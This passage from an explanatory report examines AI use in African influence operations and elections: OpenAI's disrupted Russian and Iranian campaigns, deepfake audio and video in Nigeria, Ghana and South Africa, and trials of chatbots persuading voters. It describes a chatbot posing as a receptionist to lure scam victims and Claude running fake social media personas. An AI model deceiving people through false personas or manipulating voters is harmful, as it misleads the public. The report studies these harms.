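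Empowering Ghana had about 1,500 followers on X and about 1,500 on YouTube. Even if all 3,000 had been Ghanaian voters who switched to Bawumia, they would have been less than 0.02 percent of the country's roughly 19 million registered voters, and he lost by about 15 points. OpenAI found no mainstream media coverage of the material and put the operation in Category 2.

The two discoveries could concern the same people, since both involve ChatGPT, X and the same party. But nobody has published an account, payment or web domain that connects them. OpenAI's description doesn't mention NewsGuard or the 171 accounts, although OpenAI credited Clemson with the lead in Rwanda. The available evidence isn't enough to attribute the 171 accounts to DigitSol or to count the cases as two independent operations.

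### Russian operations aimed at Africa

Stop News, a Russian operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 and again in 2025, used AI to make articles, images and later videos for websites and social media accounts. The material attacked France's and America's roles in Africa and praised Russia's.

Another operator, also probably in Russia, got into African newspapers by inventing an academic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls this operation No Bell, because one article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize to antagonise Donald Trump's team. News sites published many of the articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles, including one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*, but found no credible evidence that he exists.

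The same user wrote for Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. One page, Kenya Watchtower, was originally called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably bought it from a supplier. One of the pages had only about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it, and three new ones had almost none. OpenAI put No Bell at the low end of Category 4 because of the newspaper articles.

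ChatGPT probably saved the operators little money. The Russians paid Ephrem Yalike $50 an article in the Central African Republic, and at that rate 53 articles would have cost $2,650 to write. Good prose may not have been necessary, since one Ghanaian site published an article that somebody had garbled by deleting its dashes, apparently to hide that AI had written it. The operation depended more on editors who didn't check whether Dr Godsin was real.

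OpenAI's third African case, Fish Food, involved people linked to Rybar, a Russian media brand whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. They used ChatGPT to write posts for Rybar's accounts and for others with no declared connection to it. The main user also had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. Other prompts included questions about elections in Burundi and Cameroon, discussion of an information campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and a sketch of a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests.

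The most ambitious of these projects had an annual budget of up to $600,000. The projects were apparently sales pitches, and OpenAI found no real-world activity that matched them, so there is no basis for connecting Fish Food with the protests that preceded the fall of Madagascar's president in October 2025. The language model was used only to edit and translate a plan that relied on people to carry it out.

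### Dark Clark: who produced the spread?

The operation that spread furthest took place in Latin America. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) calls it Dark Clark. It was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Russian operators ran a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. They hired researchers in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the center published more than 60 articles. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much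 of this was original research by the staff, not AI text.

The Category 5 rating seems to rest on a set of fake emails rather than on this false organisation. In May 2026, the operators emailed schools in Lima, Peru, posing as the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one school did so.

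Peruvian and Polish outlets reported on the events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who said they supported Bandera. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) attributes the rating to the politician's response.

The published accounts do not describe any role for the center's researchers in this. It is unclear whether ChatGPT helped write the email, and any fluent Spanish speaker could have written it. The trick worked because schools obeyed what looked like an official instruction, which gave journalists a real event to report. The Company used a similar method in 2024, when it got outlets to cover a motorcycle rally in Bangui.

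ChatGPT contributed more directly to other parts of Dark Clark. The operators used it to forge documents that they passed off as leaks and to write scripts for recordings, and some of this material appeared online. Antoniuk adds that at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But in most cases, OpenAI didn't see the operators using its models for campaign content. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in some, they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

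That habit also weakens the evidence that the Company was behind Dark Clark. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* states as fact that it was, but OpenAI did not attribute the operation to any particular group. Lautman gives two reasons to suspect the Company. The operators claimed credit for actions that others had already linked to it, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about the Company and Wagner. The link is plausible but unproven, because operators who claim other people's work are unreliable sources about their own, and anyone could have read about the Company after the leak in February 2026.

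### Accounts and outlets mattered more than text

The documented cases differ mostly in how the operators got their material to an audience:

| Operation | Route to an audience | Furthest response found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Mass posting on X | Hashtags sometimes in the top ten | Not rated |
| Ghana (DigitSol) | Its own website and accounts | Very few genuine comments | 2 |
| Fish Food | Accounts with large followings | Over 150,000 views of one post | Top of 3 |
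| No Bell | Articles in African news outlets | Publication under a false name | Low 4 |
| Dark Clark | Forged instructions, then press stories | A politician's response | 5 |

Because the scale favours media coverage by design, comparing messages from the same operators and model is more informative. In one prompt, the main Fish Food user had ChatGPT write seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views.

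OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than whether AI wrote the tweets. The evidence about followers is quite strong, although six tweets are a small sample. AI wrote all six, so we can't tell from them whether human-written tweets would have done better or worse. That comparison would require tweets of both kinds from the same accounts.

In an Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed alongside Dark Clark, the operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors under seven invented names. They placed almost 100 articles. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. Across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, OpenAI has also found that content in real media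 outlets tends to reach further than content from fake accounts.

The Iranian case is also some of the best evidence that AI can help influence operators. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers who exposed the Rwandan network, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian operators write articles that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

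If he is right, AI could save operators more than the cost of writing. The Company paid up to $659 on average to place an article, so 100 articles would have cost it up to about $66,000. An operator who writes well enough to pitch articles like a freelance journalist might pay nothing. But we don't know how many editors turned the Iranians down, or how a hired English writer would have done. Most of the outlets were also small or medium-sized, and one that published Iranian material was a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post without review.

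### What the models did for operators

The Company has started using AI too. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports that the Company's coordinator in the Central African Republic, Artur Tevosyan, subscribed to ChatGPT and to Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, for a little over €20 a month each. OpenAI traced his subscription to a group of accounts that mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the country and did online research. The Company's 34 analysts did similar work in 2024, though nobody has reported that it now employs fewer of them.

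All Eyes on Wagner argues that combining such tasks can greatly speed up a campaign, and that platforms will struggle to block them because each task looks harmless. The point about detection seems right. Much smaller groups can also afford a subscription this cheap, but faster press summaries don't give an operator more readers.

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues compared what the site published before and after it began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. After the change, it published more articles, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found the AI-assisted articles about as credible and persuasive as the earlier ones.

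So the site could publish more without a measurable loss of quality, which is an uplift in production. But in the formula for votes moved, that uplift raises neither the share of voters reached nor the persuasion effect of each article. The survey paid people to read the articles, so it can't show whether more people came across them in ordinary life. The site may also have changed in other ways at the same time, and the result may not hold for articles in Hausa or Amharic, which models may write less well than English.

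### What the caught operations leave out

Low engagement doesn't prove that a message failed to persuade. Most people who read a post don't like or share it, but it could still change their minds. However, a post with no likes, from an account with few followers, has probably had few readers. View counts would be better evidence, but researchers have published few for the African networks.

Detection is a more serious problem. Clemson traced the Rwandan network through prompts its operators had posted by mistake. All Eyes on Wagner obtained Tevosyan's invoices, and OpenAI could read the Dark Clark operators' reports to their boss. More careful operators could check their posts and run a downloadable model on their own computers, where no AI company would see their prompts.

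A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described an effort to silence the government's critics that used hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. When he asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it.

The YouTube videos that OpenAI later found from the Takaichi campaign had single-digit views, and the most popular meme it found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. So at least one operation that didn't rely on ChatGPT for its content also failed to find an audience. But OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts within days.

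The tactics this user described also suggest that flooding is only a small part of what AI can do against critics. The operators filed thousands of false complaints against dissidents' accounts, spread a fake obituary of one living activist and targeted others' families. A language model could write complaints in bulk. These tactics succeed when a critic loses an account or falls silent, which a count of likes or votes would not measure.

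In 2024, an operator had to prompt ChatGPT for each batch of posts and arrange for accounts to publish them. Models can now work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If an agent could spend months building accounts that real people chose to follow, it would address the lack of real followers that made the Rwandan and Ghanaian networks fail, which better wording alone would not do.

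### AI swarms in use

The cases published since Schroeder and colleagues wrote in early 2026 still provide no clear evidence that AI swarms are running influence operations at scale. In Rwanda and Ghana, people used a model to produce content for accounts that other people or simple software could have run. Dark Clark's operators used a model mainly for paperwork.

Perhaps the closest known case is a commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025. Its operators used Claude to run about a hundred fake personas on social media, some of which promoted political figures in Kenya. Claude wrote content and also decided when each account should comment on, like or share a post. But people set the aims for paying clients, and none of the content went viral. The service seems to fall between the second level of Schroeder and colleagues' ladder, where people direct distinct personas, and the third,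 where agents adjust messages with less supervision.

Similarity between accounts is weak evidence that they form a swarm. In *Nobody Talks Like This*, Jones identified about 50 accounts that were posting about Sudan's war in support of the United Arab Emirates. The accounts used the same slogans, such as "Brotherhood's Butler", and the same odd phrasing typical of an LLM. One person with a chatbot and a list of talking points could produce the same pattern. To show that the accounts were a swarm, researchers would need evidence that they responded to events and changed tactics together without a person directing each change.

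Scammers have automated conversation further than influence operators have. According to OpenAI, a scam network probably based in Cambodia used social media ads to send Indonesian men to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot steered them to Telegram, where people using ChatGPT took over, with some replies automated. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify these figures.

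The scam shows that a chatbot can hold the attention of some strangers who are looking for company, but the operators still paid for advertisements to find them. A political operator would have to find voters equally willing to talk. The scammers could also see within days which conversations had produced money, and adjust their approach. Because ballots are secret, the operator of a political swarm could not see which conversations had won votes, and would have to rely on likes, replies or polls, which are poor guides to how people vote.

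## What have fabricated audio, images and video done in African elections?

Fabricated clips have reached large audiences before several African elections, but nobody has shown that any of them changed a result. During South Africa's 2024 election, most of the falsehoods that the fact-checking organisation Africa Check saw did not involve AI. Elsewhere, some of the fiercest disputes have been about recordings that were probably genuine.

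### The day before the vote

On 24 February 2023, the day before Nigeria's presidential election, an audio clip spread on Twitter and WhatsApp. In it, the opposition candidate Atiku Abubakar, his running mate and a state governor seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Okolo mentions the clip among early AI-made content in African elections, but making it probably did not require AI.

Shibayan (2023), in *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election*, called the clip a deepfake, but used a dictionary definition that covers any convincing alteration. Shibayan concluded that somebody had spliced together pieces of old speeches, noting that the pauses were odd, the background noise varied, and the voice that said "rig" didn't match any of the three men. CDD Fact Check's *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC to rig elections* also says the clip was assembled from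 separate recordings, and reports that a detection tool called Deepware rated it 97 percent fake. But Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, cites a technology expert who thought the forger had cloned the voices with AI. Both accounts could be true if the forger spliced most of the clip and synthesised the word "rig", though nobody has shown this.

If the clip was spliced, anyone with free audio software and some patience could have made it, so AI made almost no difference to what its maker could do.

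One of Atiku's aides denied the recording the same day, according to TheCable's *Height of desperation*, and Shibayan's check also appeared before the polls opened. We don't know how many people who heard the clip also heard that it was fake.

Shibayan estimated from view counts that thousands of people had heard the clip on Twitter. WhatsApp publishes no such counts, so the real audience may have been much larger. But Atiku lost by about 1.8 million votes. If one listener in ten had switched from him to someone other than the winner, the clip would have needed 18 million listeners to account for that margin, and only about 25 million people voted. Supporters of rival parties also did much of the sharing on Twitter, so many listeners were probably never going to vote for him. Hannah Ajakaiye, a Nigerian journalist, told the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think-tank, that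 the clip had some impact on perceptions, judging by how widely it spread. But wide sharing is weak evidence of persuasion, because people also share clips that confirm what they already think.

A clip from Ghana comes closer to the last-minute deepfake that people feared. By 3 December 2024, four days before the presidential election, people were sharing audio in which Vice-President Bawumia seemed to call Ghanaians gullible. The site Fact Check Ghana judged on 5 December that AI had generated it, according to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet. That left two days for the correction to spread. Bawumia lost, but the margin was probably far too large for one late clip to explain.

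### Real recordings dismissed as fake

The best-known African dispute over a suspected deepfake was probably about a real video. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view, while his government said little about his health. At New Year it released a video address in which he looked stiff and hardly blinked. Some of his opponents suggested it was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 soldiers seized the state radio station and attempted a coup, which failed within hours. Analysts who later examined the video found no clear sign of manipulation, and his stroke could explain how he looked.

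The soldiers said the address had reinforced doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. A real video of a visibly ill president could do that as well as a fake one, though people often cite the coup as one that a suspected deepfake caused.

Gabon shows how the liar's dividend works. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they have a reason to reject any recording they dislike. If 5 in every 100 scandal recordings are fake, voters should usually disbelieve a politician who says "that's AI". If 40 in 100 are fake, the excuse is often true, and voters can't easily tell a guilty politician's denial from an innocent one's. The dividend depends on how many fakes voters think there are, so alarming news coverage could increase it even if fakes stay rare. In Gabon, though, the doubt helped the president's opponents, and nobody used it to escape blame.

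A Nigerian case is a better example of the liar's dividend. In April 2023, five weeks after the election, a news site published a phone call in which the defeated candidate Peter Obi seemed to say "This is a religious war" and ask a famous bishop, David Oyedepo, to win him Christian votes. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported that within ten days, the audio had more than 10.3 million views on Twitter and Obi's party had called it a deepfake.

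The evidence mostly suggests that the call took place. SaharaReporters (2023) reported that an aide to Obi complained that somebody had doctored the audio to leave out context, which suggests that there was a real conversation to doctor. In the recording, Obi says he is in Onitsha, and PRNigeria (2023) found that he had tweeted about arriving there two days before the vote. ICIR's *Obi's camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation* reports that Deepware, the tool that rated the Atiku clip 97 percent fake, found no alteration, but warns that the tool's effectiveness is in question. None of this is proof, since a forger could have read Obi's tweet.

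Obi's lawyers threatened to sue Peoples Gazette, the site that had published the call. In September 2025 a spokesman said that Obi had never planned to go to court and that this did not make him guilty, according to the site (Peoples Gazette, 2025). Obi is again a leading candidate for president, but his supporters may never have minded the call, so his standing doesn't show that the denial worked. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to compare voters who heard only the recording with voters who also heard the denial.

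### Endorsements from Trump and Eminem

On 9 March 2024, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla posted a video in which Donald Trump seemed to urge South Africans to vote for uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), the new party of her father, former president Jacob Zuma. In *Trump backs South Africa's uMkhonto weSizwe Party?*, Alexander (2024) traced the footage to a 2017 American television interview, recorded six years before the party existed. Trump's lips didn't match the words, and the voice probably came from Parrot AI, a "celebrity voice generator". Somebody had also used the same interview to make Trump appear to berate Nigerians for criticising their president.

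*AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa* (Allen and Nehring, 2025) reviewed more than 100 cases from the two continents. The Trump clip was the most-shared AI content of the South African election in that study, according to *AI disinformation could threaten Africa's elections* (Gerhäusser and Schwikowski, 2025). Other fakes showed Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the ANC won, and the rapper Eminem backing a rival party, the Economic Freedom Fighters. Such videos drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to Africa Check's *Expectations versus reality* (2024), although they were so sloppy that some still carried the AI tool's watermark.

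Van Damme, a South African disinformation researcher, writes in *Disinformation, governance and the South African election* that many X users recognised the Trump video as fake, while others weren't sure. Van Damme found the voice convincing and thinks people mostly rejected the video because Trump was unlikely to endorse a South African party. Africa Check thought the fakes had robotic speech and poor accents. If Van Damme is right, better technology won't make an implausible fake much more persuasive, but it could do more for a plausible one, such as a voice note from a local councillor.

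AI made it possible to alter a 2017 interview so that Trump named a party founded in 2023, which ordinary editing could not have done. It is much less clear that the fake endorsement helped MK. The party won almost 15 percent of the national vote, a remarkable result for a new party. But a poll that Alexander cites suggested in March that the ANC could lose half its votes to MK in KwaZulu-Natal, Zuma's home province. That regional pattern suggests that voters were following Zuma, not Trump.

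Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen (2024) conclude in *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections* that AI disinformation does not appear to have had a significant impact. They base this mainly on having found few examples. A single widely believed clip could still have mattered, but nobody has identified such a clip.

### South Africa's 2026 local elections

In February 2026, the head of South Africa's electoral commission predicted that AI-driven falsehoods about particular wards would be the main problem in that year's local elections (SAnews, *IEC flags generative AI and hyper-local disinformation as risk*, 2026). By late October, researchers monitoring social media had found AI videos, including one in which the late Nelson Mandela advised people not to vote for the ANC. *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes one of the researchers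 as saying that making anyone appear to say anything can cost less than a mobile data bundle.

One AI image showed President Cyril Ramaphosa leaning out of a car and throwing banknotes to a crowd. Renaldo Gouws, a former member of parliament for the DA, posted it on 26 October, nine days before the vote, and wrote that the video evidence was "so blatant". His video showed only a convoy of official cars and a real news clip in which Ramaphosa paid an elderly woman R2,000, about $120, for some knitted jerseys. allAfrica's *Ignore AI-Generated Image of ANC Leader Ramaphosa 'Buying Votes'* (2026), republished from Africa Check, found misshapen hands and banknotes in the image, and the detection tool SynthID indicated a high chance of AI use. The article appeared on 5 November, the day after the vote.

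People were already using the real clip of the jerseys to accuse Ramaphosa of buying votes, and the fake image made the accusation more vivid.

The prediction about wards came true in at least one case, though without AI. Late on 2 November, a TikTok user posted a video of election officials in a car with a ballot box in Ward 19 of Rustenburg, a city in the north-west. Others shared it widely as proof of rigging. The footage was real, but the officials were doing their job. allAfrica's *Video of South African Electoral Commission Officials Transporting Ballots Is Not Evidence* (2026) explains that the box had an intact seal and a label identifying it as one for home visits to voters who couldn't travel. Similar videos circulated in 2024, and people reused some of that footage in 2026.

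One simpler fake was a graphic that used the public broadcaster's name to claim that the ANC's secretary general, Fikile Mbalula, wanted the party to receive the votes of everyone who died during apartheid, according to allAfrica's *No, South African Politician Fikile Mbalula Didn't Say 'People Killed During Apartheid* (2026). In an older video, Mbalula seemed to call Ramaphosa a liar. allAfrica's *Beware, South Africans, videos of politician Fikile Mbalula have been taken out* traced that clip to a real press conference in 2024, where Mbalula was discussing a different politician.

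Parties also used AI openly. The ANC's branch in Ekurhuleni, near Johannesburg, posted a minute-long video in which two DA politicians seem to plan favours for a controversial businessman. One then promises to cut off services to wards that didn't vote for the DA. The Citizen's *DA slams ANC over parody of Tania Campbell and Ekurhuleni mayoral candidate* reports that the ANC's opponents called the video a fabrication and said they would complain to the electoral commission. The South African Government's *Electoral Commission introduces new Disinformation Code ahead of 2026 Local Government Elections* describes a new code that obliged parties to label AI content and retract falsehoods within 36 hours of learning about them. Such a code can restrain a party that posts under its own name, but not an anonymous account.

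The tools had clearly improved since 2024. The Citizen's *Beware of deepfake* describes an eight-second video in which the leader of an anti-migrant group seems to say that her parents are Zimbabwean. The video's maker may have used Google's Veo 3, which can turn a single photograph into a talking video. A false confession by a local figure is more plausible than an endorsement by Eminem, and this one could not have been taken from old footage.

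### Before Nigeria's 2027 election

Nigerians vote again in early 2027, and suspected fakes are already circulating. A viral video seemed to show Florence Ajimobi, a political figure in Oyo State, making inflammatory remarks about the coming state election. In January 2026 she denied making them, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Targets Nigerian Political Figure Ahead of 2027 Elections* (2026). In May a popular commentator known as VeryDarkMan circulated audio of President Bola Tinubu, and the presidency threatened legal action. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria* (2026) calls that audio AI-generated. But the OECD uses AI to write these summaries, so they aren't independent forensic evidence.

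Fact-checkers also say parties are using fake images of crowds to exaggerate their support. The electoral commission is investigating its own preliminary voter register, which reportedly contains AI-made faces, duplicate names and dead people, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026). If investigators confirm this, the problem would be possible fraud rather than persuasion, so the formula for votes moved would not apply.

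Older methods also remain in use. A report cited in allAfrica's *AI-Generated Fake Results, Deepfakes Could Fuel 2027 Election Misinformation* (2026) found manipulated audio, old videos presented as new, and invented claims about voting procedures.

### Do AI fakes reach more people?

Published view counts give no sign that AI is necessary for a large audience, or sufficient for one:

| Item | How somebody made it | Reported views |
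|---|---|---:|
| Obi's phone call, Nigeria 2023 | Probably a real call, perhaps edited | 10.3 million |
| 294 songs praising Ibrahim Traoré, 2025 | AI | 8.6 million in total |
| Obasanjo's call for protests, Nigeria 2023 | Doctored audio | 550,800 |
| Trump "warning" Uganda's president | Footage with a false caption | Over 530,000 |
| Poll for Tshwane, South Africa 2026 | Graphic with false numbers | Over 40,000 |
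| Trump threatening Burkina Faso, 2025 | AI voice | 50 on one post |

Fact-checkers tend to pick items that are already popular, so these numbers can't tell us how far a typical fake spreads.

People can also view a post without playing its audio or video. TheCable's *Circulating audio of Obasanjo, Donald Duke was doctored to mislead Nigerians* reports on a post with audio in which a former president, Olusegun Obasanjo, seemed to call the 2023 election stolen. The post had 550,800 views, but people played the audio only 111,800 times, or about once for every five views. If the figure for Obi's call also counts views of posts, the same ratio would imply about 2 million plays.

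A successful fake can require little work. allAfrica's *Video not of Trump criticising Ugandan youth abductions* describes how the makers of the Ugandan videos took footage of Trump speaking and added a caption saying he had told President Museveni that the world was watching. The AI clip at the bottom of the table took more effort, since somebody had to fake Trump's voice. Copies appeared elsewhere on Facebook, but Dubawa's *Manipulated video falsely links Donald Trump to African military* reports that one post had 50 views and one like.

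The published totals don't show what share of the election falsehoods examined by fact-checkers involved AI. Africa Check and its partners published 69 reports on false information for the 2024 election, according to Mail & Guardian's *Beware fake information during elections, experts warn* (2024). Africa Check says only that most of the falsehoods it saw had nothing to do with AI. *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints, enlists Google, Meta and TikTok* (Patel, 2026) reports that the electoral commission had received more than 700 complaints about misinformation by 20 October 2026, many of them involving misused photographs or AI-generated content. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the first counts published investigations and the second counts complaints.

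### Belief and correction

There is little direct evidence on how many African voters believe deepfakes. Surveys mostly measure how confident people are that they can spot fakes. In a 2023 Ipsos survey, 75 percent of South Africans were confident that they could tell real news from fake, but only 49 percent thought the average person could, so at least some were probably overrating themselves (Van Damme and colleagues). A survey by South Africa's electoral commission found that confidence in recognising fake news fell from 62 percent in 2023 to 52 percent in 2025/26, according to allAfrica's *Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026). Only 18 percent said they regularly checked election information before liking or sharing it. The fall in confidence could be a healthy response to better fakes, or a sign that people have begun to doubt everything.

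Experiments on corrections are more encouraging. In 2020, the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and Britain. Some participants read a false claim, some read the claim and then a fact-check, and others read neither. On average, the fact-checks reduced false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still visible two weeks later. Reading a false claim without a fact-check raised false belief by less than 0.07 points. Many participants already half-believed the claims, so the fact-checks could lower belief by more than the claims had raised it.

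The experiments didn't test deepfakes, and these results may not hold for them because a voice or a face may be more convincing than a written claim. The researchers also showed the correction to everyone in that group, which no fact-checker can do in an election. If a correction reaches only a tenth of the people who saw a fake, a reduction of 0.59 points among those it reaches becomes 0.059 points across the whole audience, roughly the size of the increase that a false claim caused.

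Some corrections do reach people. Before the 2024 election, many South Africans heard the false claim that if they didn't vote, their vote would go to the ANC. A video correcting it by the news site Daily Maverick got about 7,000 views on YouTube but nearly 150,000 on TikTok, according to DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* (2024). Broadcasters could reach far more people, since 71 percent of South Africans rely on television for voting information.

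### Praise for a ruler without elections

Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in September 2022. Videos soon circulated of supposed pan-Africanists urging citizens to support the new government. The speakers were avatars made with Synthesia, a commercial AI tool, Gerhäusser and Schwikowski report. Some people suspected Russia's Wagner group, but nobody has proved a link.

The later material was more entertaining. The AI Incident Database's *Eminem* page lists at least 294 apparently AI-made music videos in which celebrities praise Traoré. They appeared on 127 YouTube channels between March and May 2025 and had 8.6 million views by the end of May, an average of about 29,000 each. AI probably made the videos easier to produce, because editing could not make a famous singer perform a new song about Traoré, and hiring impersonators for 294 songs would have been expensive.

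The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* argues that such videos inflate rulers' popularity and drown out scrutiny. Election results can't be used to test this in Burkina Faso, because Traoré's government has banned political parties and abolished the electoral commission. The article doesn't measure any effect on Burkinabe opinion, and it notes that the largest share of posts promoting the myth of Traoré often comes from outside Burkina Faso. A Ghanaian or Kenyan who admires him because of a song isn't keeping him in power. The songs might still weaken foreign pressure on him, or make military rule more attractive to young people elsewhere, which surveys could detect.

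### False results, violence and trust

Fakes can also do damage after voting ends. Until the official declaration, people want results and have few reliable ones, so a forged result sheet or a cloned voice announcing a winner could spread easily. If the official result then differs, supporters of the supposed winner may conclude that the election was stolen. A false poll could add to this suspicion, because anyone who believed it would doubt the real result. The fake poll for Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria, put the ANC at 43 percent, while legitimate surveys had it at 24 to 26 percent, according to allAfrica's *Disregard Fake Poll* (2026). A forger can make a false poll or result sheet in a spreadsheet, so AI helps more with fakes in which an official seems to speak.

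South Africans have already seen such a campaign, though it used real pictures. Three days before the 2024 vote, MK members stormed the electoral commission's storage facilities and posted photos and videos of blank ballot boxes, implying that somebody was stealing votes. Van Damme and colleagues credit researchers' early public warnings with limiting the harm, while commentators think MK lost interest after doing unexpectedly well. If the commentators are right, the outcome could have been worse had the party done badly.

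South Africa's worst recent violence, the July 2021 riots in which more than 300 people died after Jacob Zuma's arrest, didn't require AI either. According to Van Damme, South Africa's Human Rights Commission found that people had used social media to organise and celebrate looting and to spread falsehoods. allAfrica's *Rigging Claims, Xenophobia Raise Fears of Polling Station Tensions* (2026) reports that in November 2026, claims of rigging appeared alongside posts blaming foreigners, which raised fears of trouble at polling stations. A fake confession like the one about Zimbabwean parents could be dangerous in that atmosphere, even if it changed no votes.

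AI's effect on trust is harder to assess. The share of South Africans who trust the news fell from 61 percent in 2022 to 57 percent in 2024, but Van Damme and colleagues found no notable decline that they could link to AI. Bizcommunity's *A belief vs a real dispute* reports that claims of rigging continued online after the 2026 results. People made such claims long before deepfakes existed, so their persistence is weak evidence about AI's effect.

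Akintunde Babatunde, who runs a journalism centre in Abuja, thinks the deeper danger in Nigeria is that people will doubt authentic information. In a DW article republished by allAfrica, he described a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a rally and then claimed that the clips were manipulated. The lawmaker was clearly trying to exploit the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake. Whether this succeeded depends on whether voters or the police accepted the excuse.

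### Are votes the right measure?

Judging deepfakes by their effect on votes directly tests the common fear that they will decide elections. It also makes it harder to switch to vaguer harms, such as lost trust, when no evidence of persuasion appears. Many things can reduce trust, including corruption and power cuts, so a decline is easy to blame on AI whatever the cause.

But votes are a poor measure of other kinds of damage. A fake result sheet appears too late to change a vote, and a military ruler may not hold an election at all.

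It is better to measure each harm separately and ask each time how much AI added. For violence, this means finding out whether the people involved had seen the fake, and whether a mislabelled video would have angered them as much. For trust, it means surveying similar people who did and did not see fakes. By this standard, AI has added little to stories about rigging in South Africa, because real footage of ballot boxes has worked well enough. AI can add more when a forger needs a particular person to appear to say something new, as with Bawumia's supposed insult or the songs for Traoré. Nobody has yet measured how those fakes affected the people who heard them.

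## How persuasive are AI systems in controlled trials?

When researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, it usually changes more minds than a campaign video, a professional canvasser or a champion debater does. Opinions barely change when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it slips in political arguments. Almost all of this evidence comes from Britain, North America and Poland. In the one election trial that has given chatbots to African voters, the chatbots aren't meant to persuade anyone.

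### Arguing for a candidate

Most of these trials are survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign each paid participant a message or conversation within a questionnaire. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes trials before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. About two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one of them, and then rated their preference again. Each chat had three rounds of messages, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The model had instructions to stay polite, use facts and adapt its arguments to the participant's stated preferences.

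A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of a typical advertisement, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards him. The shifts were larger, up to about 10 points, among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles who took part in 2025. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* notes that it is hard to say why they were larger.

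Because a change in preference score may not change a vote, Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. David Rand, a senior member of the team, said roughly one in ten people in Canada and Poland switched, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). But the published effects on vote choice mostly compare people who talked to opposing chatbots. Canadians who talked to the chatbot for Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to choose him than those who talked to the chatbot for his rival, Pierre Poilievre. That gap includes the votes Carney lost among people who talked to Poilievre's chatbot. Compared with participants' answers before the chat, Carney's chatbot gained him 5.0 points and Poilievre's gained him 7.2. These smaller numbers are a better guide to what a party could gain if its rival had no chatbot. In the United States, the equivalent gains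 were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

The American chatbots also slightly increased how likely their candidate's supporters said they were to vote, by about 2.5 points out of 100. They did not significantly discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

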